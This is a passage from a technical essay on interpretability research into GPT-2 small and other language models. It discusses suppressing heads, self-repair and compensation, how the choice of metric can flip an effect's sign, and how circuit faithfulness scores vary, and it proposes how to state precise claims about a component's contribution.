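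Cutting either path raises the loss, so by this measure both paths help and they don't oppose each other. Yet their effects on the suppressed token's logit should have opposite signs. Suppose that head 10.7 directly lowers the logit by 1 and that its influence on head 11.10 raises it by 0.3, for a net effect of −0.7. If 0.7 is about the right amount of suppression, then cutting the direct path leaves too little and cutting the path through 11.10 leaves too much, so both cuts make the prediction worse. Whether the paths are opposed therefore depends on the metric, and McDougall and colleagues report the loss and the KL divergence but not the signed effect of each path on the logit.

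The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, which are not suppressing heads, are the clearest case in a language model of one study measuring opposite signs along two paths from the same component. Wang and colleagues found that both heads help through the values of the S-inhibition heads and hurt through their keys. This meets the test for a route-relative claim, because the prompts, the metric and the state of the other heads were the same in both experiments and only the receiving input changed. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the net effects in the clean run are +0.18 for 0.1 and +0.54 for 3.0, so the helpful paths outweigh the harmful ones.

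Head 0.1 also shows that more than one of the four claims can be true of the same head. Its net effect is +0.18 when we patch it out of the clean run, but −0.14 when we patch its clean output into the reference run. It is therefore both path-dependent and background-dependent, and we could not have inferred one from the other.

Copy suppression may explain why name mover 9.6 promotes "Mary" directly but hurts overall in the clean run. When McDougall and colleagues broke down why head 10.7 attends to "Mary" rather than "John", heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most. So 9.6 raises Mary's logit directly, but it also makes 10.7 attend more to "Mary", which lowers that logit.

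This account combines three studies. Confirming it would require patching 9.6's output only in the input to 10.7, using the same prompts and metric as for the net effect. No published measurement of that kind seems to exist. Other later heads also respond to 9.6, so the path through 10.7 may be only part of the explanation.

The handwritten-digit neuron in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* is a stronger case, though it is not from a language model. It is stronger because the paper patched the positive and negative paths as separate groups and found effects of the predicted sizes.

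### When the metric changes the sign

Suppose a head lowers John's logit by 2 and Mary's by 1, and leaves the other logits unchanged. The logit difference between Mary and John rises by 1, so by that metric the head helps. But in the same patched run, Mary's logit falls relative to every token except John, and its probability may well fall too.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, guard against this with a stricter metric:

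three-name margin = logit of the right name − the larger of the logits of the repeated name and an unrelated name

In the example, if the unrelated name starts just below "John" and the head does not affect it, the margin falls although the logit difference rises. The distinction mattered in their results. When they removed a set of heads that seemed to promote the wrong name in four early versions of Pythia models, both measures improved in all four. The confidence interval for the logit difference excluded zero in all four, but the interval for the margin excluded zero in only two when they allowed for the similarity of prompts built from the same template.

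Measuring effects in probability can also hide harmful components. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives a conceptual argument for this in certain settings. Suppose we patch clean activations into a reference run in which the right answer has a probability of 1%. A component that adds 1 to the answer's logit raises the probability to about 2.7%, while one that subtracts 1 lowers it to about 0.4%. The effects are equal in logits, but in probability the harmful one is about a third of the size. It can never exceed one percentage point, because the probability can't fall below zero. A threshold for important components could easily miss it.

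Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several metrics for every patching experiment, at least one of them continuous and roughly linear in the logits. If a head's effect has the same sign under every metric, that sign is less likely to depend on the choice of metric.

### Suppression in other models

Suppressing heads also occur in models other than GPT-2 small. When McDougall and colleagues repeated their test of attention weights on GPT-2 medium, the two heads that stood out were among the three that most suppress the right answer on IOI. Across several models, heads that suppress names on IOI also tend to suppress the continuation of repeated random sequences, which is the opposite of what induction heads do. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scores highest on both kinds of suppression. The suppression is therefore probably a general behavior that happens to hurt performance on IOI.

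Dahiya and Blondin studied heads that suppress names in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. These heads help on IOI because they suppress "John", the wrong answer. Even on one task, whether such a head helps depends on which name it suppresses.

Dahiya and Blondin mainly study how this ability develops. Early in training, the models go through a phase when they choose the repeated name more often than the right one. At its lowest point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name on only 31.7% of prompts, below the 50% expected by chance, while its loss on ordinary text kept falling. During this phase, some heads already copied the repeated name, but the head that would later suppress it gave less than 1% of its attention to the second mention. Transplanting the fully trained version of the suppressing head into the early models produced between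 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training brought.

One explanation for 10.7 is that its suppression corrects naive copying. If so, suppression should appear alongside copying during training, which McDougall and colleagues had proposed checking. In these Pythia models, copying comes first and suppression follows. That fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because the Pythia heads may not work in the same way as 10.7.

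Training can also reverse an effect. In a few middle layers of the 160-million-parameter model, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with its value from a sentence that had another name in that position. This raised the logit difference by 0.95 in the early model, so the original state was hurting, but lowered it by 4.12 in the fully trained model. Random vectors of the same length produced almost identical changes. The reversal fits none of the four claims, because the two measurements come from networks with different weights. A claim about a component therefore has to include the version of the model it applies to.

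We know much less about larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues noticed that some components have a consistently negative direct effect on the right answer. But they compared direct and total effects only for the 45 components with the largest positive direct effects, so we can't tell from their comparison whether the negative ones also hurt overall. No published study appears to have measured a suppressing head's effects along separate paths in a language model of that size or larger and found opposite signs.

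## Compensation: when later components offset an earlier one

Heads that promote the right answer can also have opposing effects along different paths. When researchers remove such a head, the answer's score often falls by less than the head was directly adding, because later components change their output and make up part of the loss, an effect called compensation or self-repair. The head therefore raises the score along its direct path but also holds back later components that would raise the score if the head were missing.

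Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the score, and later components make up 70% of the loss when we remove it. The score then falls by only 0.3, so the head's net effect is +0.3. Its effect through the later components is −0.7, which opposes the direct effect but doesn't outweigh it. The net effect becomes negative only if compensation exceeds 100%. At 120%, for example, removing the head would raise the score by 0.2.

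### Backup and erasure

A later component can make up a loss in two ways, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, illustrate with small causal models. It may start to promote the answer once the head is gone, or it may have been working against the answer and stop. With the numbers above, the two cases look like this:

| | Later component adds, head present | Later component adds, head removed | Score without the head, compared with normal |
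|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Erasure | −0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

The path through the later component has an effect of −0.7 in both cases, but the intact network gets the full 1.0 from the head with backup and only 0.3 with erasure. To tell backup from erasure, we have to look at what the later component writes in a normal run.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure compensation with a subtraction:

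self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair is a path-specific effect with its sign flipped. Suppose we ablate the head for every later component but let its clean output through on the direct edge. The ablation lowers the logit by 0.2 and the direct edge adds back 0.5, so the logit ends up 0.3 above its clean value. The indirect paths together therefore have an effect of −0.3. The sum is exact as long as the rescaling factor s stays fixed, because the logits are then linear in what each component writes. If a head has a positive direct effect, any positive self-repair means that its indirect paths oppose its direct one, and self-repair larger than the direct effect means that the head hurts overall.

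### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues tested a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Their metric was the logit of the model's top prediction, relative to the average logit. They worked with whole attention and MLP layers instead of single heads:

1. Run the model normally and calculate each layer's direct effect.
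2. Replace one layer's output at the last token with its output from another prompt. Repeat this with 15 other prompts.
3. Calculate the direct effects of all later layers again.
4. Add up the changes in those direct effects. The total is the compensation.

McGrath and colleagues found that, on most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would do, even though later layers also lost an input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to promote the answer much more strongly, while the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. They also found erasure, with many later MLPs lowering the top prediction's logit. These MLPs lowered it less after the ablation.

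In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more after early ablations, but when the researchers ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLPs that stopped erasing.

A line fitted to compensation against direct effect had a slope below 1 for every attention layer past layer 13. Compensation for these layers was therefore incomplete on the whole, and a layer that helped directly typically also helped overall. But the slope describes a trend across prompts, so compensation could still exceed 100% on some of them. A layer also combines many heads, which may behave differently.

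### Overcorrection by single heads

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time on ordinary text, in models from several families with up to 7 billion parameters. Each head matters on only a few tokens, so they averaged its self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in the later layers. The amount varied too much between heads and between tokens for a single percentage to describe it.

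Rushing and Nanda found that on some tokens, self-repair was far larger than the head's direct effect, and ablating the head raised the logit of the right token. In these cases, the head helped directly but hurt overall. They don't report how often this happens, but they plot 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed compensation on average, though the results varied widely between tokens. A third, head 20.14, had large direct effects on some tokens, but these had no clear relation to the effect of ablating it.

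Individual tokens are weak evidence, however, because the result depends on the donor prompt, which supplies the replacement activation. McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 donor prompts because their results varied a lot from one to another. A token may look overcorrected only because a particular donor happened to help. Averaging over many donors for the same token would settle this.

The name mover 9.6 promotes the right name directly but seems to hurt overall in the clean run. It is a better case because its net effect of −0.47 is an average over 1,000 pairs of prompts.

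Rushing and Nanda also looked for the MLP neurons responsible. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most usually did so by lowering the right token's logit less than before. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron made up for 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The opposing path therefore runs through different neurons on different prompts, and averaging over prompts could make each of them look unimportant.

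### The share due to rescaling

The rescaling factor s can produce some compensation even without a later head or MLP. It is proportional to the length of the residual stream after subtracting the mean. A head that promotes the likely next token often writes in roughly the same direction as other components. Removing it shortens the stream, so s falls and everything else in the stream has a larger effect.

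Let s be the factor in the clean run and s′ the factor after the ablation. For a head with no later components, Rushing and Nanda derive:

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × clean logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and s/s′ is 1.02, so rescaling multiplies the logit left after removing a head by 1.02. Removing a head with a direct effect of 1 changes the logit by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, so rescaling offsets 18% of the loss. Removing a head with a direct effect of 0.15 changes it by 0.2 − 0.153 = +0.047. With these numbers, any head with a positive direct effect below about 0.196 would appear to hurt overall.

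This kind of reversal has little effect on which answer the model gives. Multiplying all the logits by 1.02 widens the gaps between them but keeps them in the same order, so the model becomes slightly more confident in its top answer.

Rushing and Nanda measured how s changed when they ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. s fell on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer could raise the correct token's logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. Heads and MLPs in the same layer of a Pythia model work in parallel, so only the rescaling could have caused this increase.

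They estimate that rescaling contributes around 30%, but they are inconsistent about what this is a percentage of. Where they report the measurement, it is a share of the head's direct effect. In the introduction and discussion, it is a share of the self-repair, which would be a smaller amount whenever compensation is incomplete. The appendix supports the first reading. They also explain there that they capped each token's share at 0% and 100% because the raw values were often extreme, so the figure could partly mean that rescaling outweighs the direct effect on 30% of the tokens. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

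### From a name mover to a suppressing head

In the IOI circuit, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 draw the attention of head 10.7 to "Mary", and 10.7 then lowers the logit for "Mary", counteracting the name movers' direct effect. Removing either name mover should weaken this suppression, which compensates for the removal. McDougall and colleagues calculate that copy suppression explains 39% of self-repair in one setting.

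The order of the layers restricts these paths. Name mover 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.7, so neither receives the other's output. Any opposing path from 10.0 through a negative name mover must therefore go through 11.10.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the eight backup name movers copy "Mary" only when the name movers are knocked out. If so, the backups should provide another set of opposing paths. But according to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, these heads were chosen for having a direct effect above a 2% threshold after the knockout. A head could pass that threshold without having changed at all. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also report that only four of the eight behaved like name movers.

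Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked by measuring each head's net effect with the name movers intact and again with them ablated. Here are their results for seven of the backups, with head 10.7 for comparison:

| Head | Role | Name movers intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |
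| 10.6 | Backup | | | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | Backup | | | +0.07 |
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.10 | Backups that resemble name movers | | | 0.02 or less in size |

Three of the four heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Head 9.0 can't receive anything from the three name movers, because they are all in layers 9 and 10, so it writes exactly the same vector after they are removed. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to the two name movers in layer 9, but on this measure they hardly do. These three heads look more like weaker name movers that always contribute than like backups.

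Head 10.2 fits the original description best, since it does almost nothing in the intact model and helps after the ablation. Head 11.2 changes more, but it starts out harmful, and more than half of its change is the loss of that harmful effect. Head 10.7, which isn't a backup head, changes the most in the table. So most of the compensation in these figures seems to come from heads that stop suppressing "Mary", and less from heads that start promoting it.

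These changes in net effects match the effects of paths from the name movers only under certain conditions. If a head affects the answer only through its direct edge, the change in its net effect equals the change in its contribution along that edge. The path from the name movers through 10.2 would then have an effect of about −0.26. But a head in layer 10 can also act through later heads, so the figures for 10.2 and 10.7 are less reliable as path effects than the figure for 11.2, which is followed only by an MLP and the rescaling. For the same reason, the ablation could increase the direct effect of 10.1 or 10.10 while some later component offsets the increase. Patching the name movers' outputs only in the input to each of these heads would measure the paths properly.

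### Is compensation an artefact of ablation?

Nobody removes heads from a model in normal use, so studying compensation might teach us only how a damaged network behaves. Rushing and Nanda take this possibility seriously because they had assumed that self-repair served a purpose, then found that part of it results from how the network rescales the stream when normalising it. Other instances may have equally uninteresting causes.

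It is also unclear why training would produce a defence against damage that never occurs. Wang and colleagues suggested that the defence might come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too much on any of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a Chinchilla model DeepMind had trained without dropout. They suggest that training itself may sometimes break components and so reward robustness, although they call this conjecture.

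The objection is weakest against erasure, because later MLPs lower the top prediction's logit even in an intact model. That alone doesn't prove that they are responding to a particular head, since some earlier component could cause both the head to raise that logit and the MLPs to lower it. If ablating the head makes the MLPs lower the logit less, the head was one of the causes.

Backup is harder to defend because the later head does little on the prompt until we remove an earlier component. Yet Rushing and Nanda saw backup name movers copying names on ordinary text. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups copied names as well. This suggests that the backups can copy names as the name movers do, but copy less when the name movers have already done it.

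Rushing and Nanda offer a speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the stream holds a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces whatever error remains. An earlier head that copies the name leaves little error for a later one to correct, so removing the earlier head makes the later one correct more. This would happen without any special defence against damage. In support, they found that some heads write less when their own output is already in the stream. When they tripled the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium and added it to that head's input, the head's direct effect fell. But the hypothesis doesn't seem to cover every head, since they informally observed that other components don't compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads.

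Rescaling also happens in every normal run, since anything that lengthens the residual stream vector reduces the weight of everything else in it. But the amount of compensation it produces depends heavily on what replaces the head. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, freezing s during the experiment, or using path patching instead of patching whole components.

### Corrections between neighbouring layers

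Newer evidence comes from models running normally. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to add a vector that pointed partly opposite to the one added by the layer just before it. Their measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. If the two vectors are equally long, a value of −0.2 means that the second layer removes a fifth of what the first added.

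Patrawala and colleagues then tested whether the second layer was responding to the first. They scaled the first layer's output in the second layer's input from zero to twice its normal value. The second layer's opposition increased almost linearly with the strength of that output. Small changes, which keep the network close to its normal state, produced the same kind of response as large ones, which is evidence against the artefact objection. When they removed the first layer's output completely, the second layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output, as a backup would. They caution that this extreme state never occurs in normal use and that a different mechanism may cause the response.

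The correction is selective. For a small change in a given direction, let λ be the amount that the next layer adds in that direction for each unit it receives. The path around the layer carries 1 and the path through it carries λ, so 1 + λ remains:

| λ | What remains after the next layer | Relation between the two paths |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.5 | They reinforce each other |
| 0 | 1 | The next layer doesn't respond |
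| −0.7 | 0.3 | They partly cancel |
| −1 | 0 | They cancel exactly |

Patrawala and colleagues estimated λ for the fifty directions in which the first layer wrote most strongly. In pairs where the second layer opposed the first overall, the values clustered around −1 and, less often, around +0.5, so the second layer cancels some of what the first wrote and reinforces other parts. In other pairs, the values clustered around 0. The researchers suggest that one layer adds several candidates and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but haven't tested this.

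Such correction develops during training and isn't built into the architecture. OLMo 7B showed no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through training. It had appeared by 21% and then grew stronger.

This shows that opposing paths are common in the residual stream of models such as Llama 3.1 8B, but not that they change an answer's score. A layer may cancel something that doesn't affect the next token. The study also found no such pattern in GPT-2, so the pattern can't explain compensation in the IOI circuit.

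There is little evidence from larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, the two strongest components that Lieberum and colleagues found had much smaller total effects than direct effects. Compensation by later components would produce this gap, but nobody has traced the paths responsible. Nobody seems to have published measurements of compensation in the largest models now in use.

### Causes that single ablations miss

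Compensation can also hide a component from researchers altogether. In the paper with the hiker and boulder example, Mueller argues that ablating components one at a time misses causes when several are each sufficient. Researchers usually test a suspected cause by removing it and checking whether the effect disappears. If two heads can each produce the right answer alone, the model still gets the answer right when either one is removed, and researchers wrongly conclude that neither head is a cause.

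Philosophers distinguish two versions of this problem. In overdetermination, both causes act, as when two bullets hit a victim at the same moment and either would have killed him. In preemption, one cause acts and the other would have acted if the first had not, as when a trainee assassin shoots while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. It is preemption when a backup head copies "Mary" only if the name movers are missing.

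Whether ablating a head shows its effect depends on the metric. Suppose that "Mary" leads "John" by 4 logits and that two heads each add 3 logits to that lead. Removing either head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still gives the right answer, and a researcher who measures only accuracy will conclude that neither head matters. Removing both leaves −2, and the answer is wrong. The logit difference shows the effect of removing even one head, because the heads' contributions are added together. If a head writes directly in favour of "Mary" but ablating it leaves the logit difference unchanged, something later in the network must have offset the loss.

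Measuring the direct effect will therefore find such a head even when ablation doesn't. It won't find components at earlier tokens, because they can't write to the final prediction directly. If two heads both signal that "John" is a repeat and one signal is enough for the S-inhibition heads, both may look irrelevant by either measure.

We could ablate heads in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Wang and colleagues already suspected that the name movers shared a function, so they knocked them out together and found the backups without searching every group. Patching clean activations into the reference run takes less compute than ablating groups, because it tests whether a head is sufficient while its substitutes are inactive.

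Heimersheim and Nanda are not very worried about the problem, because compensation is usually incomplete. If 70% of a large effect disappears, the remaining 30% is normally still visible. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to have much larger effects than the rest, so even a substantial underestimate rarely changes which ones a search selects. They accept that components near the threshold could be misclassified, and that compensation may fully offset or even outweigh the original effect on a narrow set of prompts.

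Both replies concern the size of an effect, so they don't help when compensation exceeds 100%. A search that kept only the heads with the most positive effects in the clean run would discard name mover 9.6 as one of the most harmful heads in the model, even though it writes the right name to the output.

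## How to state a claim about a component's contribution

Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small writes the right name to the output, yet removing it seems to improve the answer. One researcher could say that it helps and another that it hurts, and neither claim is precise enough to test. A testable claim names everything that could have changed the answer:

| What to name | How leaving it out can mislead |
|---|---|
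| The component, and the version of the model | In Pythia-160M, the same patch improved the answer early in training and damaged it at the end. |
| The paths | Head 0.1 helps through the values of the S-inhibition heads and hurts through their keys. |
| The metric | A head that lowers "John" by 2 logits and "Mary" by 1 improves the logit difference while lowering the right answer's logit. |
| The prompts | Head 10.7 hurts on IOI prompts but reduces the average loss on web text. |
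| The reference | Head 5.5 has the second-largest net effect against sentences with three unrelated names, but drops out of the top 26 when the reference swaps the two names. |
| The background | The effect of head 10.7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27 once we ablate the name movers. |
| The size and its spread | Head 10.7 hurts on average, but probably helps on about one pair of prompts in eleven. |

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, their benchmark for interpretability methods, that the reference and the metric largely define the task. For example, if the reference replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model chooses the right name over a random name, not how it produces the right name.

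For head 10.7, a full statement might be: "On 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with three-name sentences as the reference, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small has an average effect of −1.25 on the logit difference along all its paths together, when the rest of the model runs normally. The standard deviation across pairs is about 0.9." Most of these details stay the same throughout a study, so researchers can state them once and then mention only what changes.

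### An effect belongs to a change

The claim also needs to state the direction of the change from the reference. Weinberger (2022), in *Path-Specific Discrimination*, argues that path-specific effects describe what happens when a particular change in the cause passes along some paths and not others, and that they don't divide a total effect into independent contributions from each path. A different change can have a different effect along the same path, so he considers talk of a path's "contribution" ambiguous.

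The direct effect of a change can depend on its direction. Suppose an employer never hires unqualified applicants, and hires 60% of qualified white applicants but only 40% of qualified black ones. A black applicant is unqualified but would have been qualified if she were white. If we change only the race that the employer sees, she is still unqualified and her chance of being hired stays at zero. A white applicant is qualified but would have been unqualified if he were black. If we change only the race that the employer sees, his chance falls from 60% to 40%. The direct effect is zero from black to white and 20 percentage points from white to black, although the employer applies the same rule to both.

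Weinberger also asks whether discrimination has to do with the path or with the effect along it. In this example, the employer's rule is discriminatory even though the direct effect is zero for the first applicant.

Interacting paths cause the same problem in a network. The effect of path c, for example, depended on whether path m was active. Switching c from its reference value to its clean value in the reference run raises the metric by 2, but switching it from clean to reference in the clean run also raises the metric, by 1. A reader told only that "c contributes +2" would wrongly expect cutting c in the clean run to lower the metric.

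### Deleting, cutting and steering

Researchers who want to alter a model usually have one of three changes in mind. They can delete a component, cut one of its edges, or steer it, which means pushing its output to a value they choose. Each is a different change, so each needs its own measurement. The last column gives the change in the metric for component C from the linear example, with effects of +2 directly and −3 through D:

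| Intervention | What it changes | What predicts the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete C | C's output, for every reader | The net effect in a normal run, measured with the same replacement | +1 |
| Cut the edge from C to D | What D receives from C | The effect along all paths that start with that edge | +3 |
| Steer C to twice its value | C's output, for every reader, beyond its normal value | A measurement at the new value | −1 |

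Because the example is linear, the two path effects are enough to predict all three results. In a real network, the effect of deleting a component can be a poor predictor of the effect of steering it. Suppose a component raises a head's attention to "Mary" to 0.998, and the metric includes a term equal to 4 times that weight. Deleting the component may lower the metric by several logits if the weight then collapses. But doubling the component's strength can raise the metric by at most 4 × 0.002, or about 0.01, because the weight can't exceed 1.

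Results from steering may also fail to carry over to other prompts. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used one prompt to find a circuit that should encourage plural verbs. When they patched it on another prompt, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

### Four loose claims, rewritten

"This head promotes the answer" is usually a claim about the direct path. A more precise claim for head 9.6 is "On IOI prompts, with three-name sentences as the reference and the other heads held at their clean values, head 9.6 of GPT-2 small raises the logit difference directly and through the MLPs." To test this, we patch the head's output only where the MLPs and the final sum receive it, then report the average fall in the logit difference and its spread. We can't infer from this claim what happens if we delete the head, which in this case seems to improve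 the answer.

"This head is harmful" usually refers to the net effect, as in the full statement about head 10.7. We can confirm that claim by patching the whole head out of normal runs on new prompts from the same templates. We can't infer from it whether every path from the head is harmful, or whether deleting the head would improve the model on other text.

"This head is unimportant" is the hardest of these claims to support, because a small average can hide large effects. A better version sets a limit: "On IOI prompts, the effect of this head on the logit difference has an average size below 0.05, both along its direct edge and along all its paths, whether we patch the head in or out." We ignore the sign of the effect on each prompt before averaging, so help on some prompts can't cancel harm on others. To confirm the claim, we patch the whole head in both directions and then patch its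 direct edge. Both directions matter because some heads, such as 8.6, look unimportant in one and essential in the other. Even the better version doesn't cover what the head would do if another were missing. Head 10.2, for example, does almost nothing until the name movers are removed.

"This circuit explains the behaviour" often means something like "When we replace every head outside these 26 with its average over three-name sentences, 87% of the mean logit difference on IOI prompts remains." Confirming this requires ablating those outside heads together on new prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using a narrow set of prompts to find a circuit but a wide one to confirm it, so that everything the circuit supposedly responds to varies. They also warn that such a test doesn't show that the circuit is the smallest that would work. The test also doesn't show that the circuit includes the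 components that make the answer worse.

### Harmful components in circuit scores

Heimersheim and Nanda give an extreme case in which a circuit could contain half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, and still appear to recover the model's full performance. Suppose the metric is 0 without any of five components, four of which add 2 each while the fifth subtracts 4. The full model then scores 4, and so does a circuit with only two of the helpful components.

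A common score for circuits, called faithfulness, compares the circuit with the full model and with an "empty" circuit, in which everything is ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

| Components in the circuit | Metric | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 | 1 |
| Two helpful ones | 4 | 1 |
| All four helpful ones | 8 | 2 |
| The harmful one and two helpful ones | 0 | 0 |

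The second circuit gets a perfect score although it omits the most influential component. The last circuit includes that component and the same two helpful ones, but scores no better than an empty circuit.

Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use faithfulness for two purposes, finding the components that help and finding all the components that matter, and propose a separate score for each. Both scores use circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's edges to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, so circuits made of helpful components score highest. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, so the best value is 0. Brunello and colleagues used these two scores to compare whole paths with single edges.

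CPR would be 1 if every circuit matched the model exactly. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports values of about 2.5 for GPT-2 small and more than 5 for Gemma-2 2B on the IOI task. Leaving out harmful components probably accounts for some of the excess over 1.

CMD is supposed to reward a method for finding harmful components too, but *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that it can penalize this. A method that correctly gives a harmful component a large score will add it to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens CMD. Our example supports this objection. If we add components in order of absolute effect, the first circuit contains only the harmful one and has a faithfulness of −1.

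Nikankin and colleagues saw a similar problem in practice and reserved a minimum share of each circuit for helpful edges. This improved CMD in some of their tests and worsened it in others. The score also then depends on a ratio that they had to choose separately for each model and task. If the aim is to explain the model, a simpler remedy is to publish each component's signed effect alongside the score, so that readers can see which harmful components a circuit includes or omits.

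KL divergence may catch some omissions that the logit difference misses but, as Heimersheim and Nanda say, it also tracks variation that may be unrelated to the task.

A score can also be misleading about edges. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of testing the same circuit in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. One keeps only the edges that the search selected. The other keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit might include only component C's direct edge, with its effect of +2. The looser test would also keep C's edge to D, with its effect of −3, so it could not confirm a claim about the direct edge alone.

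### How much circuits vary

Even a well-chosen score describes one circuit from one search, and another search may find a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) trace part of this variation to differences in an edge's effect from prompt to prompt. They patched the edges of GPT-2 small one at a time on individual prompts, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the effect of such an edge has the opposite sign from its mean on about 2% of prompts. With a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, which would raise that share above 16%.

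Averaging over prompts reduces noise, but the sign of an edge's score can still depend on which prompts were sampled. Nikankin and colleagues drew ten samples of prompts and found that 9.1% of the edges they scored in GPT-2 small had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others. Keeping only the edges with a consistent sign raised CPR in all six validation tests, but made CMD worse in GPT-2 small and Qwen-2.5. So the filter makes it easier to find helpful edges, though it may discard edges needed to reproduce the model's behavior.

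Circuit searches turn these scores into a yes-or-no choice about each edge, which can amplify small differences. Méloux and colleagues measured how much the resulting circuits overlap using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. They repeated the search on 100 datasets, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. The average index was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts.

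Wording seems to matter more in a study by Wu and colleagues, who found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. This doesn't necessarily contradict Méloux and colleagues, who did not reword the prompts for that task and looked for circuits across whole datasets instead of single prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. That goes further than their evidence, since many phrasings could still share a few circuits, but the difference between the two groups is a good reason to name the templates in any claim.

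Some of the variation comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it. The usual method multiplies an activation's total change by its average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead divide the change into steps and multiply each step by the gradient at that point. When they tested this on four samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a guarantee that a circuit stays the same if the examples change by a limited amount, though the guarantee doesn't cover the choice of metric.

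Changing the method can have a much larger effect. Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits found by seven versions of the search in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the most typical circuit for each of three tasks, and three of the comparisons gave a Jaccard index below 0.1. The comparison on IOI means little, because every circuit for that task disagreed with the model's answer on at least 69% of prompts. The other two are from the task of completing a date with a later year, where the circuits disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Two versions of the search can therefore find circuits that work about equally well but share few edges.

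Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied more choices at once to test whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of published settings for GPT-2 small on IOI, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less. Mahale then converted each circuit into a short description of its location and size, and the descriptions differed in 73% of pairs. The most common description placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

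Much of that disagreement comes from size, since the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the description, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. Among random circuits, 38% of pairs did, so the search does find something real. Fixing the metric made the most difference, reducing the original 73% to 59%, while fixing the sample of prompts barely changed it.

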